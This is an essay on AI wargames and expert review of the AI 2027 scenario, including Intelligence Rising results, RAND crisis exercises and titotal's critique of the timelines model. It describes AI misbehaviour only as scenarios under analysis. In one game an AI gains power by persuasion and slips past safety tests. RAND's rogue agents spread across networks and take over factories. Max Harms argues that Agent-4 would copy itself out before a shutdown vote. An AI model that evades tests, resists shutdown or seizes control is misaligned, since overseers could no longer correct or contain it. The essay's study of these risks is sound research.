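Fixed rules make one game easier to compare with the next, which is why Avin and colleagues expected to see patterns more clearly in their semi-structured games than in the free-form ones. The facilitator still has to use judgement, though. Some players proposed products or founded organisations that the system didn't include, and somebody had to decide what happened to them. The number of possible research projects also overwhelmed some players, who chose at random or took the first one that looked good enough. The designers think this overload is partly a fault of the game and partly a real problem that fast AI progress could cause.

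### The debrief

After the last round of their games, Avin and colleagues reveal whatever the facilitator had kept hidden, such as secret research. The players judge how well their role met its goals, discuss which events surprised them, and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. A former diplomat could object, for example, that China would never have accepted an offer that the dice allowed it to accept. Avin and colleagues consider this feedback essential for correcting the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. In every debrief, they also warn players that the game assumes fairly rapid progress, an assumption that experts dispute.

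If the game is testing a narrative, the facilitator should also use the debrief to go through the story's main events from the starting moment onwards, asking each player why their actor did or didn't do the same. A list of results wouldn't distinguish a player who considered nationalising the company and rejected it for a good reason from one who never thought of it, and only the first player's decision is much use to the writers.

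### From a surprising move to a changed text

A narrative has to leave out nearly everything its characters could have done, including options its writers never considered. When a wargame player makes a move that would change the plot, the writers learn that they had assumed the player's character wouldn't make it.

For example, in the exercise China has a copy of the superhuman coder but fewer chips to run it on. A player might publish the weights. The American company would then lose its customers, and dozens of rivals could catch up. In AI 2027, the committee's choice in October is hard mainly because DeepCent is two months behind, so the narrative depends on China keeping what it steals to itself. If many companies had been running a superhuman coder since May, pausing one of them would achieve little.

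The writers should first ask the player what China hoped to gain. They should then ask someone who studies the Chinese leadership whether the move is plausible, and perhaps put another player in the same position to see what they do. The first player may have been bored or misunderstood the rules. Or the expert may say that Beijing would never give such a tool to its own critics, in which case the writers need only add a sentence explaining why China keeps the weights to itself. If the move still seems plausible after these checks, the writers have to change the plot or add a branch.

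A game without surprises is harder to interpret. It may mean that the story is sound, or that the players had read it, shared the writers' views or ran out of time.

### What the public record shows

The AI Futures Project gives three different counts of its tabletop exercises. On the scenario's website, it says that about 25 informed AI 2027. On its About Us page, it says that the scenario drew on more than a dozen, with hundreds of different people, and that the team has developed and run over 30 iterations of the exercise.

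The scenario probably drew on about 25 games. That figure is consistent with the other two, since 25 is more than a dozen and the count of over 30 covers every run of the exercise, whether or not it influenced the text. At 8 to 14 players each, 25 games would have 200 to 350 places, which fits "hundreds of different people" better than the 96 to 168 places in a dozen games.

No public record appears to link a particular passage of AI 2027 to a particular game. The team describes the games' influence only in general terms and has published little about how the exercise works. One developer interested in building the online version found almost nothing about the rules in the project's summary and asked where to find a write-up. Readers therefore can't tell whether a player's move led the writers to add the theft, the leak or the committee, or whether the games mostly confirmed what the writers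 already expected. A short log of each surprising move and what the writers did about it would answer this.

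## What AI wargames have found and how far to trust them

The AI Futures Project has published little about the results of its games, but findings are available from Intelligence Rising and RAND's "Day After" games. In every such game, the designers settle some things beforehand and the players decide the rest. Only the players' decisions are evidence of how people might behave, so readers have to work out whether a finding comes from the players or the designers.

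### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent.

The findings depend heavily on what the three facilitators remember, because they filled in a form recording what happened for only 17 of the games. A colleague who hadn't run any games gave each facilitator the forms from their own games, asked them to list lessons separately, and then helped them group their answers into 12 recurring patterns. Most of the patterns come with a word such as "often" or "usually" instead of a count.

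In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave a team about to deploy its most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. Many of these players knew the risks well. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to. People playing companies also spent a lot of time telling governments how much safety mattered, then cut corners near the end of the game.

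The rules explain some of this. A team can win by deploying such an AI safely, and several teams often reached the technology together on the final turn, so a team that waited had no later turn in which to benefit. A real company would still exist after delaying a product by six months. Players also risk only losing a game, although a real chief executive would have far more money and power to gain from going first. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

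Some groups did pause earlier, before anyone had built AI that advanced, perhaps because people find it easier to stop when such AI is still some way off than when they could have it that turn. These groups' games often ended better, though the facilitators suspect that such pauses are less realistic.

Theft was one of the most common events across the games. Teams stole the weights of rivals' models or the secrets of their algorithms, and victims often found out only near the end. This seems to support AI 2027, in which China steals Agent-2. The game made theft attractive, because every team had a score for cyber power and could act in secret. But each team had only two policy actions per turn and could have used them for something else, so theft was common partly because players chose it.

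In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. The facilitators say they worry much more about a war over AI than they did before running the games. They also acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum, which gives the losing side little reason to hold back.

In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to seize its chip factories. The invasions slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

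Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly, and usually at least one party broke it. The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. That question may have given some players the idea of cheating, though real governments would need little prompting to consider it.

Players running governments mostly reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. The global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. This decline was partly built into the game, because the designers made companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments acted early. But players rarely acted early, even after seeing this cycle repeat several times in one game.

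The facilitators also report that, in the games, China behaved more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously. When an American election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, agreements tended to collapse. These findings are weak evidence about either country because the players came mostly from Europe and North America, and none of the in-person games took place in China. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. The results may mainly reflect what Westerners interested in AI think of the Chinese government and of Republicans.

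### What an absence from 43 games proves

Suppose that in each game there is some fixed chance, p, that a team delays deployment. The chance of seeing no delay in 43 games is (1 − p)⁴³. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 7 percent. If teams delayed more often than that, 43 games without a single delay would be a surprising run of luck, so 7 percent is a reasonable upper limit. (The facilitators didn't offer the choice in quite every game, but with 40 games the limit would still be about 7 percent.)

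The calculation assumes that the games were independent, but they weren't. The same three people ran them, under nearly the same rules, and compared notes as they went. They found many of the groups by word of mouth. If this made the 43 games only as informative as ten independent ones, the upper limit would be 26 percent.

The limit also applies only to games of Intelligence Rising with similar players. A thousand more games without a delay would lower it below 0.3 percent, but wouldn't improve estimates of how often a real company would delay. That would require evidence that companies decide in roughly the way the teams do, which more games of the same kind can't provide.

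### RAND's crises

RAND's "Day After" games are shorter and narrower. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about a crisis, discuss what to recommend, then learn that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss their recommendations again.

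RAND's exercises are closer to structured discussions than to wargames, because RAND writes both turns beforehand and nobody plays an opponent. Players therefore can't learn how China would respond to their advice. RAND uses the exercises to find out what officials would need to know, which capabilities they would want the government to have, and which plans they would want written in advance.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one crisis wargame. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer networks around the world, and are taking over factories.

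The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to respond before China could move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

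RAND's designers withheld the culprit's identity, so the players' uncertainty about it isn't a finding. The players did show that the possible responses conflict, and they looked for some that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating datacentres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In every run they also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it, because it would need to know which machines were out there and many of their manufacturers are abroad.

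In the Cyber Surprise scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI called LING MAO that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and the United States begins to lose its secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and banks, and Taiwan's systems fail as a typhoon approaches. The newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that RAND ran six sessions in 2025 and that players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. The players had little reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how close American models were to matching it.

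This supports AI 2027's picture of one side's lead in AI alarming the other into considering extreme measures. But games also make people more aggressive. The defence publication War on the Rocks warns that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that doesn't match reality. In a two-hour simulated crisis meeting, waiting for better intelligence feels like declining to play, while a real committee can meet again the next day. Players also don't have to live with the retaliation, as a real president would.

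RAND has since applied the method to many other crises:

- **Biology.** Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, used ten exercises with 119 participants. In the story, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.
- **Foreign influence.** RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacks AI infrastructure. Players thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, and didn't need to be very convincing.
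- **The economy.** RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games. In nearly all of them, players warned that AI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also noticed that income tax would bring in less money just as more people needed help.
- **Europe.** Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in the role of cabinet ministers. Criminals were misusing FlowGPT, a model whose developer the government itself had funded, and acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

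In the second turn of the European exercises, a rival of FlowGPT's developer released an equally powerful model for anyone to download, with few safeguards. Ministers had at least been able to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer in the first turn, but this no longer helped because criminals could switch to the rival's model.

Each scenario in RAND's reports has to be judged by its own number of runs, because the crises differ too much for their results simply to be added together. Another of the reports covers 26 games on five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control, and a further one covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios. Adding the four runs of Robot Insurgency, the six of Cyber Surprise, and the biology, influence and economic games brings the total to 96, but the reports overlap in their dates and some of their scenarios, so they probably count some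 games twice. By the calculation above, something that never happened in the four runs of Robot Insurgency could still happen in up to about half of all runs.

Across the scenarios, players kept asking for written plans and for a government that can evaluate AI models without relying on the companies that make them. The request for plans is hardly surprising, since RAND asks players which plans they would want. The request for independent evaluation is more informative. European officials made it when FlowGPT's developer was their only source on how dangerous the model was, and American players made it while trying to understand a rogue AI or a Chinese one. But a single organisation designed all these crises, and in each of them the players lacked reliable information about an AI. Nobody has tested how much the request depends on that lack by giving half the groups a trustworthy evaluation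 in the first turn and seeing whether they decide anything differently.

### Players, facilitators and the missing superintelligence

RAND made an effort to recruit people who knew the jobs they were playing, but its groups still varied widely. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs of Robot Insurgency. In one run, all 11 players were officials, while in another, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. A result that appeared in both runs is stronger because it doesn't depend on which group was playing. But RAND doesn't break most findings down by group, so readers can't check whether the officials wanted the same things as the analysts.

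All five conference sessions of Intelligence Rising took place at gatherings of the effective altruism community, many of whose members already work on AI risks. Such players are more likely than most to raise safety, which may explain why somebody championed it in almost every game, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues report. The absence of any delay is harder to explain this way, because the players' views should have made delay more common.

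Facilitators influence the results more than any player does. In Intelligence Rising, they differed in how they decided whether a government could nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI was. They also designed the game and wrote the paper about it. They admit that they pushed the stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to, and that the three of them are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

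In 2019 the game's designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to shake players' assumptions and partly so that world politics would still look familiar by the end. By 2024 they thought the exaggerated pace had been closer to reality than their own estimates. This is some evidence that people in the field had been too cautious in their forecasts. It doesn't show that the game can predict progress, because the designers chose the pace themselves.

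As Adler found when he played the AI, a person can't plan like a superintelligence. RAND avoids this problem by writing the AI's actions into the script, and the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency never communicate, so nobody has to invent what they would say. Researchers can still study how people respond to a dangerous AI, but none of the three series can show what such an AI would do or whether people would notice in time.

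### When the opening changes the result

A participant in two AI Futures games has described how changing the starting assumptions reversed the outcome. In the first game, the US government was far more worried about AI taking over, and more competent, than players expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, a policy the AI Futures Project calls Plan A, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it considered American dominance through AI as unacceptable as extinction. The other players acted as they thought the real actors would, and the AIs won easily.

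The participant explains the outcomes by bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad than China. In the first game, it could carry on without a deal and would probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the second game, China wanted the deal but had nothing to offer the American government and a leading company, neither of which cared about the risk. It couldn't even persuade Brazil, a trading partner, to support its proposal, because Brazil's player was afraid to oppose the United States.

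This is a good argument, but the two games add little evidence for it. If a coin toss had decided each game, the results would still have differed half the time. The designers also had the AI's player draw the AI's goals at random from a range of good, bad and mixed ones, so the goals may have differed between the two games. Better goals in the second game might have saved everyone without any help from China. To separate the effects of the government and the AI's goals, someone would have to hold the goals constant and play each opening several times.

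China may also have played badly. Kokotajlo thinks it could have been bolder, and would like to see whether it can win by pressing for a deal early. The game's late start left China little time, and starting two years earlier might change the result.

Some of what happened in the second game is useful even if the game was unrealistic. At one point, conventional missiles destroyed datacentres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because it makes most new AI chips. Suppose the world has 100 million chips and Taiwan makes 5 million a month. One month's production is then 5 percent of the total. If missiles destroy 80 million chips, one month's production is 25 percent of what remains. A writer can check this reasoning without trusting anyone who took part, and then ask whether the leaders in a story have thought of it.

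The AI's player also gained a lot of influence through persuasion, well before the AI was superhuman at it, because by then every important person needed an AI adviser. The AI also used conflicts between people. The companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, and this AI sought power while keeping to some ethical limits. This lesson is harder to check, because the players and the facilitator decide how persuasive the AI is in a game. The participant doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive.

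### Comparing role-play with real conflicts

Researchers can test role-play more directly by using it on real conflicts whose outcomes are known. Kesten Green, a researcher in New Zealand, gave people descriptions of such conflicts and a list of possible decisions, including the one the parties had made. Some people judged which decision was most likely, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how parties with different interests choose. Others took the roles of the parties and negotiated with one another, and Green counted each group's decision as a forecast. He calls this method simulated interaction.

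In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) had 21 game theorists make 99 forecasts about six conflicts. They did better than people using unaided judgement but worse than role-players. Their advantage over unaided judgement came from including a conflict in which the parties didn't interact. *Role Play Works* reports that for the other five conflicts, 28 percent of the game theorists' forecasts were right, compared with 27 percent for unaided students. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 27 percent was no better than chance.

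*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the test to eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research.

| Method | Forecasts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Simulated interaction | 105 | 62% |

Students played the roles, so the advantage didn't come from expertise. This is encouraging for designers of AI wargames, who can rarely recruit senior officials. Experts who worked systematically through similar past conflicts also did fairly well, getting 45 percent of their forecasts right. Experts' unaided opinions were much less reliable, and their confidence was no guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 28 percent of their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 percent of 35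 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, that gap could be luck.

In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a reply to Green's 2002 study, J. Scott Armstrong argued that parts of the study's design favoured game theory, so role-play's true advantage was probably greater than the 44 percent reduction in errors Green found. Armstrong worked with Green on this research, though, so his support isn't independent.

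There are stronger reasons to be cautious about applying the result to AI. Eight conflicts are a small sample, however many people forecast each one. The first six were disputes between employers and workers, between companies, or between other private parties, and nobody involved had to imagine a new technology. The right answer was always on the list of options, whereas players in the AI Futures exercise can do anything they can describe and might never mention the right answer.

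Players in an AI wargame also make many decisions in a row. Suppose role-players get each decision right 62 percent of the time and five decisions matter. If the errors are independent, they will get all five right about 9 percent of the time. Game theorists, at 31 percent per decision, would do so only 0.3 percent of the time, but the role-players would still usually get the final state of the world wrong. After their first mistake, they would also be making decisions about a situation that the real actors would never face.

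Green's results therefore favour a different kind of game from the one that follows AI 2027 for eight months. His 105 simulations averaged about 13 per conflict, and most involved four or five people. Someone could test a single decision from the story in the same way, for example by having 13 groups play the committee that must choose in October 2027 whether to pause. Each group would start with the same evidence about Agent-4 and the same news about DeepCent. If 11 groups voted to continue, the writers would have more reason to treat the "race" ending as the likely one, whereas an almost even split would be a reason to give both endings equal weight. The result would still depend on the evidence and news the writers supplied.

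### Language models as players

Organisers rarely run the same game 13 times, because people are expensive and busy. War on the Rocks notes that wargamers usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, which would be unacceptable in other sciences. Language models seem to offer a solution, because a program can run hundreds of games overnight, change one detail, and run them all again.

The same article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that games played only by language models aren't wargames, because people study wargames to learn how humans think under pressure, and a model's choices show only how the model behaves. The article responds to work in which Payne had models face each other over nuclear strategy. It accepts that studying models' behaviour, which Payne calls "machine psychology", is worthwhile, but argues that this offers little insight into a nuclear crisis that people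 control.

That objection is convincing for roles such as the President or the Chinese leadership, but weaker for the AIs that are among the main characters in scenarios like AI 2027. A person playing Agent-4 is less intelligent than the character and is also not an AI. A language model is at least trained in a broadly similar way to Agent-4. But it would still be playing a part described in a prompt, and today's models might behave quite differently from a system that has spent months doing its own research.

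Large numbers of runs can also give a false sense of precision. If one model plays the President in 1,000 games and nationalises OpenBrain in 700 of them, the margin of error is only about three percentage points. But those games measure one model's tendencies, as if a single person had played the President 1,000 times. Testing models from several companies would help, though these models are trained on much of the same text. For recent models, that text probably includes AI 2027 and thousands of comments on it, so they may repeat the story's choices, as human players who have read it might.

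Using a language model as the adjudicator has a similar problem. It will estimate a cyberattack's chances of success more consistently than a tired facilitator would, which makes games easier to compare. But if its estimate is wrong, it will be wrong in every game, and perhaps nobody present will know enough to object.

These weaknesses matter less when organisers use models to decide what people should play. They could run the AI Futures game several hundred times with a cautious United States and several hundred with a cautious China, keeping the AI's goals the same. They could then repeat the runs with the start date moved back by a year. If the ending didn't depend on which government was cautious, there would be little point in having a dozen officials spend an afternoon comparing the two. If it changed with the start date, the effect of that date would be worth testing with people.

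Models can also help combine notes from many games. For its 26 economic games, RAND had staff record the discussions on a standard form, used an internal AI tool to combine the findings, and reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. This makes it practical to compare far more games than three facilitators can remember. But a tool that looks for common themes could easily omit the one unusual move a scenario writer would most want to know about, so the original notes are worth keeping.

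## Collecting expert feedback and acting on it

The designers of the AI Futures wargame fix the speed of AI progress before play begins, so players can't discover errors in it, but people who read AI 2027's supplements or run the code behind them can. The AI Futures Project invited this kind of criticism before and after it published AI 2027, and the mistakes people found depended a good deal on how it asked for feedback.

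### Comments on drafts

Most teams start by sending people a draft and asking what is wrong with it. The team says on the scenario's website that more than 100 people gave feedback, while the AI Futures Project says on its About Us page that hundreds reviewed the text. The larger figure may include people who read a draft without commenting. About 80 agreed to be named, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of near-term AGI.

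With that many readers, somebody will probably know whether a chip factory can make as many chips as the story requires. But commenters mostly respond to what the draft says, so they are more likely to question a sentence about the theft of Agent-2 than to propose a different plot, and few will check a formula.

The Centre for Future Generations consulted fewer people, 20 experts recruited in the summer of 2024, and asked them more specific questions. It sent them a first draft in September and held feedback sessions in November. It asked all of them whether the scenarios were plausible, what was missing and whether the main actors behaved credibly. It also asked specialists questions about their own fields, such as whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. Staff then grouped similar comments, checked them for consistency and drew up a list of changes.

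One of those changes affected the plot. The Centre had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Some experts thought the two countries might act more cautiously and stay hostile for years without fighting. The two outcomes call for different policies, so the Centre wrote both as the two endings of Arms Race.

The Centre excluded people who worked for AI companies, to keep commercial interests out. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027's reviewers included some AI company employees. Employees know how a company really decides to release a model, but they may also have reasons to play down its dangers. A team that wants their knowledge could ask them factual questions but leave judgements about risk to others.

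### Independent forecasts and anonymous rounds

Someone who reads a draft has already seen the authors' numbers, and may not move far from them. A team can avoid this by asking other forecasters for their own estimates. Four people from FutureSearch did this for AI 2027's timelines, takeoff and revenue forecasts. (One of them, Tolga Bilge, also appears on the list of people who reviewed the text.)

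The timelines model gave a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder with FutureSearch's numbers, four or five years later than with the team's own. The team published the forecasts side by side so readers could see how much reasonable people disagreed. This comparison didn't test whether the model itself was sound, because FutureSearch had changed its inputs but not its structure.

The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, also collects separate estimates but then lets the experts learn from one another. Each expert answers the same questions alone. An organiser circulates a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and everyone answers again, usually for two or three rounds. Because nobody knows who said what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without embarrassment.

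Suppose 20 experts estimate how much a superhuman coder would speed up AI research. In the first round, 15 say about fivefold and five say twofold. The five give a lower estimate because they expect researchers to spend most of their time waiting for experiments, and the organiser passes this reason on to the group. If eight of the 15 then lower their estimates, they may have overlooked the waiting time. If nobody changes their estimate, the disagreement is real and the team should publish both numbers. But people also move towards the majority view simply because most others hold it, so agreement in the last round can look more meaningful than it is.

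The Centre for Future Generations says it used elements of the Delphi method. It collected written comments over several months, but it also held online discussions where the experts debated each other, so they weren't anonymous throughout. The AI Futures Project doesn't describe any Delphi rounds for AI 2027.

### Payments, bets and rival stories

Checking someone else's model is tedious, and few people will do it unpaid. When the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, it offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast, if the new view would have made the scenario substantially different. It also offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

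Unlike a request for comments from friends and colleagues, these payments reward people for disagreeing. But they are small for the work involved. A critic who spent 50 hours on the code and earned $500 would make $10 an hour. The team also decides whether a critic has changed its mind, so critics have to persuade the people least inclined to agree.

The largest payment is for a rival scenario because a good one can challenge the team's choice of questions as well as its answers. An expert who estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive has accepted it as the milestone to watch, but someone writing a different scenario can leave it out. David Abecassis, who gave ideas and feedback early in the project, wrote an alternate branch that the team links to from its website. Later, a critic who writes as titotal entered the team's scenario contest with a story called "Slopworld". He said it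 wasn't a forecast, so it illustrates another possible future but isn't an argument that this future is likelier.

The team also offered to bet with its critics. The researcher Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would be less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. According to the AI Futures Project, he will win $100 if he is right in April 2028 and pay $800 if he is wrong, so the bet makes sense only if he is at least 89 percent sure. Such a bet shows how strongly a critic disagrees, which margin comments seldom do. But the team found that most of the bets people offered depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028, so they provided little feedback on the rest of the story.

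### titotal's critique of the timelines model

The most consequential criticism came after publication, when titotal (2025), a computational physicist, posted *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. He had read the timelines forecast's code, rebuilt its curves, and run them backwards to see whether they matched the past. Lifland checked the article for errors before it appeared.

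The main dispute was about the accelerating version of the time-horizon trend. In this version, the length of task an AI can handle starts at 15 minutes and doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time. The second doubling would then take 4.05 months and the third about 3.6 months.

The write-up described this curve in words, so titotal worked out the equation. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon after time t is:

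H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the model's parameter values and t in months, this becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). The table compares it with steady doubling and counts 2,000 hours as a working year. Neither column includes the speedup the model adds when AI helps with research.

| Months from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
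| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The curve reaches infinity at T₀/α, which is 45 months here. If each doubling were 5 percent shorter than the last instead of 10 percent, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months. Yet the original model used 10 percent in every simulation, ignoring any uncertainty about α.

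The date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If AI could at first manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, then with the same T₀ and α it would reach 15-minute tasks after 44 months and an infinite horizon in the 45th. titotal took this as a sign that the curve had little to do with AI's actual abilities.

He also found that the data weren't enough to show which curve was right. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 points on METR's graph and could hardly tell the fits apart. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six defensible curves, which put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

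By running the model backwards, titotal found a different problem. The model assumed that AI already made research about 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it about 8.5 times as fast (Lifland's median), and it interpolated between the two. Extended into the past, the same calculation implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. But Jurkovic, one of the two main forecasters, had estimated that AI tools made progress in algorithms only 3 to 30 percent faster.

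### What the team conceded and what it rejected

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied immediately and paid titotal $500. They said his points wouldn't significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later added a note that they might. The AI Futures Project published a fuller answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, about half a year after the critique.

The team agreed that the backwards run had exposed a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code set the research speed at the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which are the speed that AI adds. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 is 0.87, so the speed halfway should have been 1.87. Correcting the formula delayed the median date of the superhuman coder by nine months.

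Another critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. After the team fixed all the problems that he and titotal had found, and a few it had noticed itself, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

The team also withdrew one of its arguments for faster doubling, which was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal noticed, shorter delays make progress look faster than it is. If a company finishes two models 24 months apart but releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the public sees them 18 months apart.

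A graph on the AI 2027 website was wrong too. It appeared to show the model's forecast, and Kokotajlo and Alexander had publicly compared new AI systems with it, but it was a simplified curve that Lifland had drawn. The team later found that this curve had a bug too. They apologised and added real model runs to the graph. They also argued that the mistake had understated their case, because the model's typical run predicted slower progress in 2025 than the graph did. Compared with that run, the new systems would have looked further ahead of expectations.

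But the team kept the accelerating curve. Lifland now thinks the 45 percent chance he gave it was too low. If an AI is better than people at coding tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite by definition. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives, the trend must speed up first. He also stands by the earlier argument that longer tasks need few new skills.

These are reasonable arguments that the trend will speed up eventually, but weaker evidence that it had begun to in early 2025, when the horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland himself suspects that the effect becomes substantial only when tasks take weeks or months. A May 2025 version of the model allowed the speedup to start later, although titotal thought this made the curve even harder to justify.

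The team's better answer to the nanosecond example was that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and its horizon would reach infinity after about 163 years. This removes the absurd result, but it doesn't show that the real trend follows the curve.

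They also disagreed about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal offered no forecast of his own and advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid making some forecast. A student deciding whether to spend three years at law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless, even if she never writes down a probability. That is fair, but she could also reason from a rough range of dates, and a precise-looking model may make her more confident than she should be. The team has since added a warning to its write-up that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

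The team's next model, released in December 2025, reflected several of the criticisms. It starts its simulations in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened. It also drops RE-Bench, the set of research tasks that the second method relied on. As titotal had shown, the team fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores but then used its own estimates in the simulation instead.

Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027 before publication, but it was still published with the bug. *The practical value of flawed models* recounts experimenting with the code and distrusting the accelerating curve, but missing several of the faults that titotal found. titotal found them by rebuilding the model and testing it on years whose results he knew. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praises this approach and remarks that people get such critiques by publishing a wrong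 answer at length.

### Two criticisms of the story

Critics can doubt the plot even if they accept the forecasts. In the "race" ending, the AI that controls the world releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030, lets them spread quietly and then triggers them. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He notes that people in the same story have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and thinks a world with such medicine would also have much better protection against disease.

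Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so these defences would lower that number to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. He makes similar arguments about software, where AI could find security flaws before release, and about persuasion, where people could have their own AIs to warn them of manipulation. The defences needn't be perfect, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

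A defender of the story can reply that by 2030 nobody is left to build these defences independently. The American and Chinese AIs have merged into one, and people have let it run much of the economy, so the attacker may control the factories making air filters and the software checking for viruses. Buterin recognises this, and his argument requires that local authorities control their own security, that the AI can't hack all of them at once, and that it doesn't control what everyone reads. The disagreement is therefore more about whether power stays spread out until 2030 than about biology. Buterin thinks governments can influence that, and he regards a race to build one dominant AI as dangerous even if its builders mean well.

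Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he agrees with most of the scenario but says that the hopeful "slowdown" ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

In AI 2027, Agent-4 waits in its datacentre while a committee decides whether to shut it down. Harms argues that an AI trained on the internet will have read the scenario and will know that the committee might vote against it. If it expected an even chance of losing the vote, it would have a strong reason to copy itself elsewhere first.

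Harms also doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would worry enough about misalignment. They are used to managing people, so he expects them to ask for closer supervision of the AI even though they would need a different kind of AI. If one country did go back to an older model, he thinks the other would overtake it.

The writers had conceded that this ending depends on luck. Harms acknowledges that it wasn't meant to be realistic, but he thinks it is even less likely than they believe. Better forecasts of computing power wouldn't resolve the disagreement, but a wargame could at least test the committee's vote.

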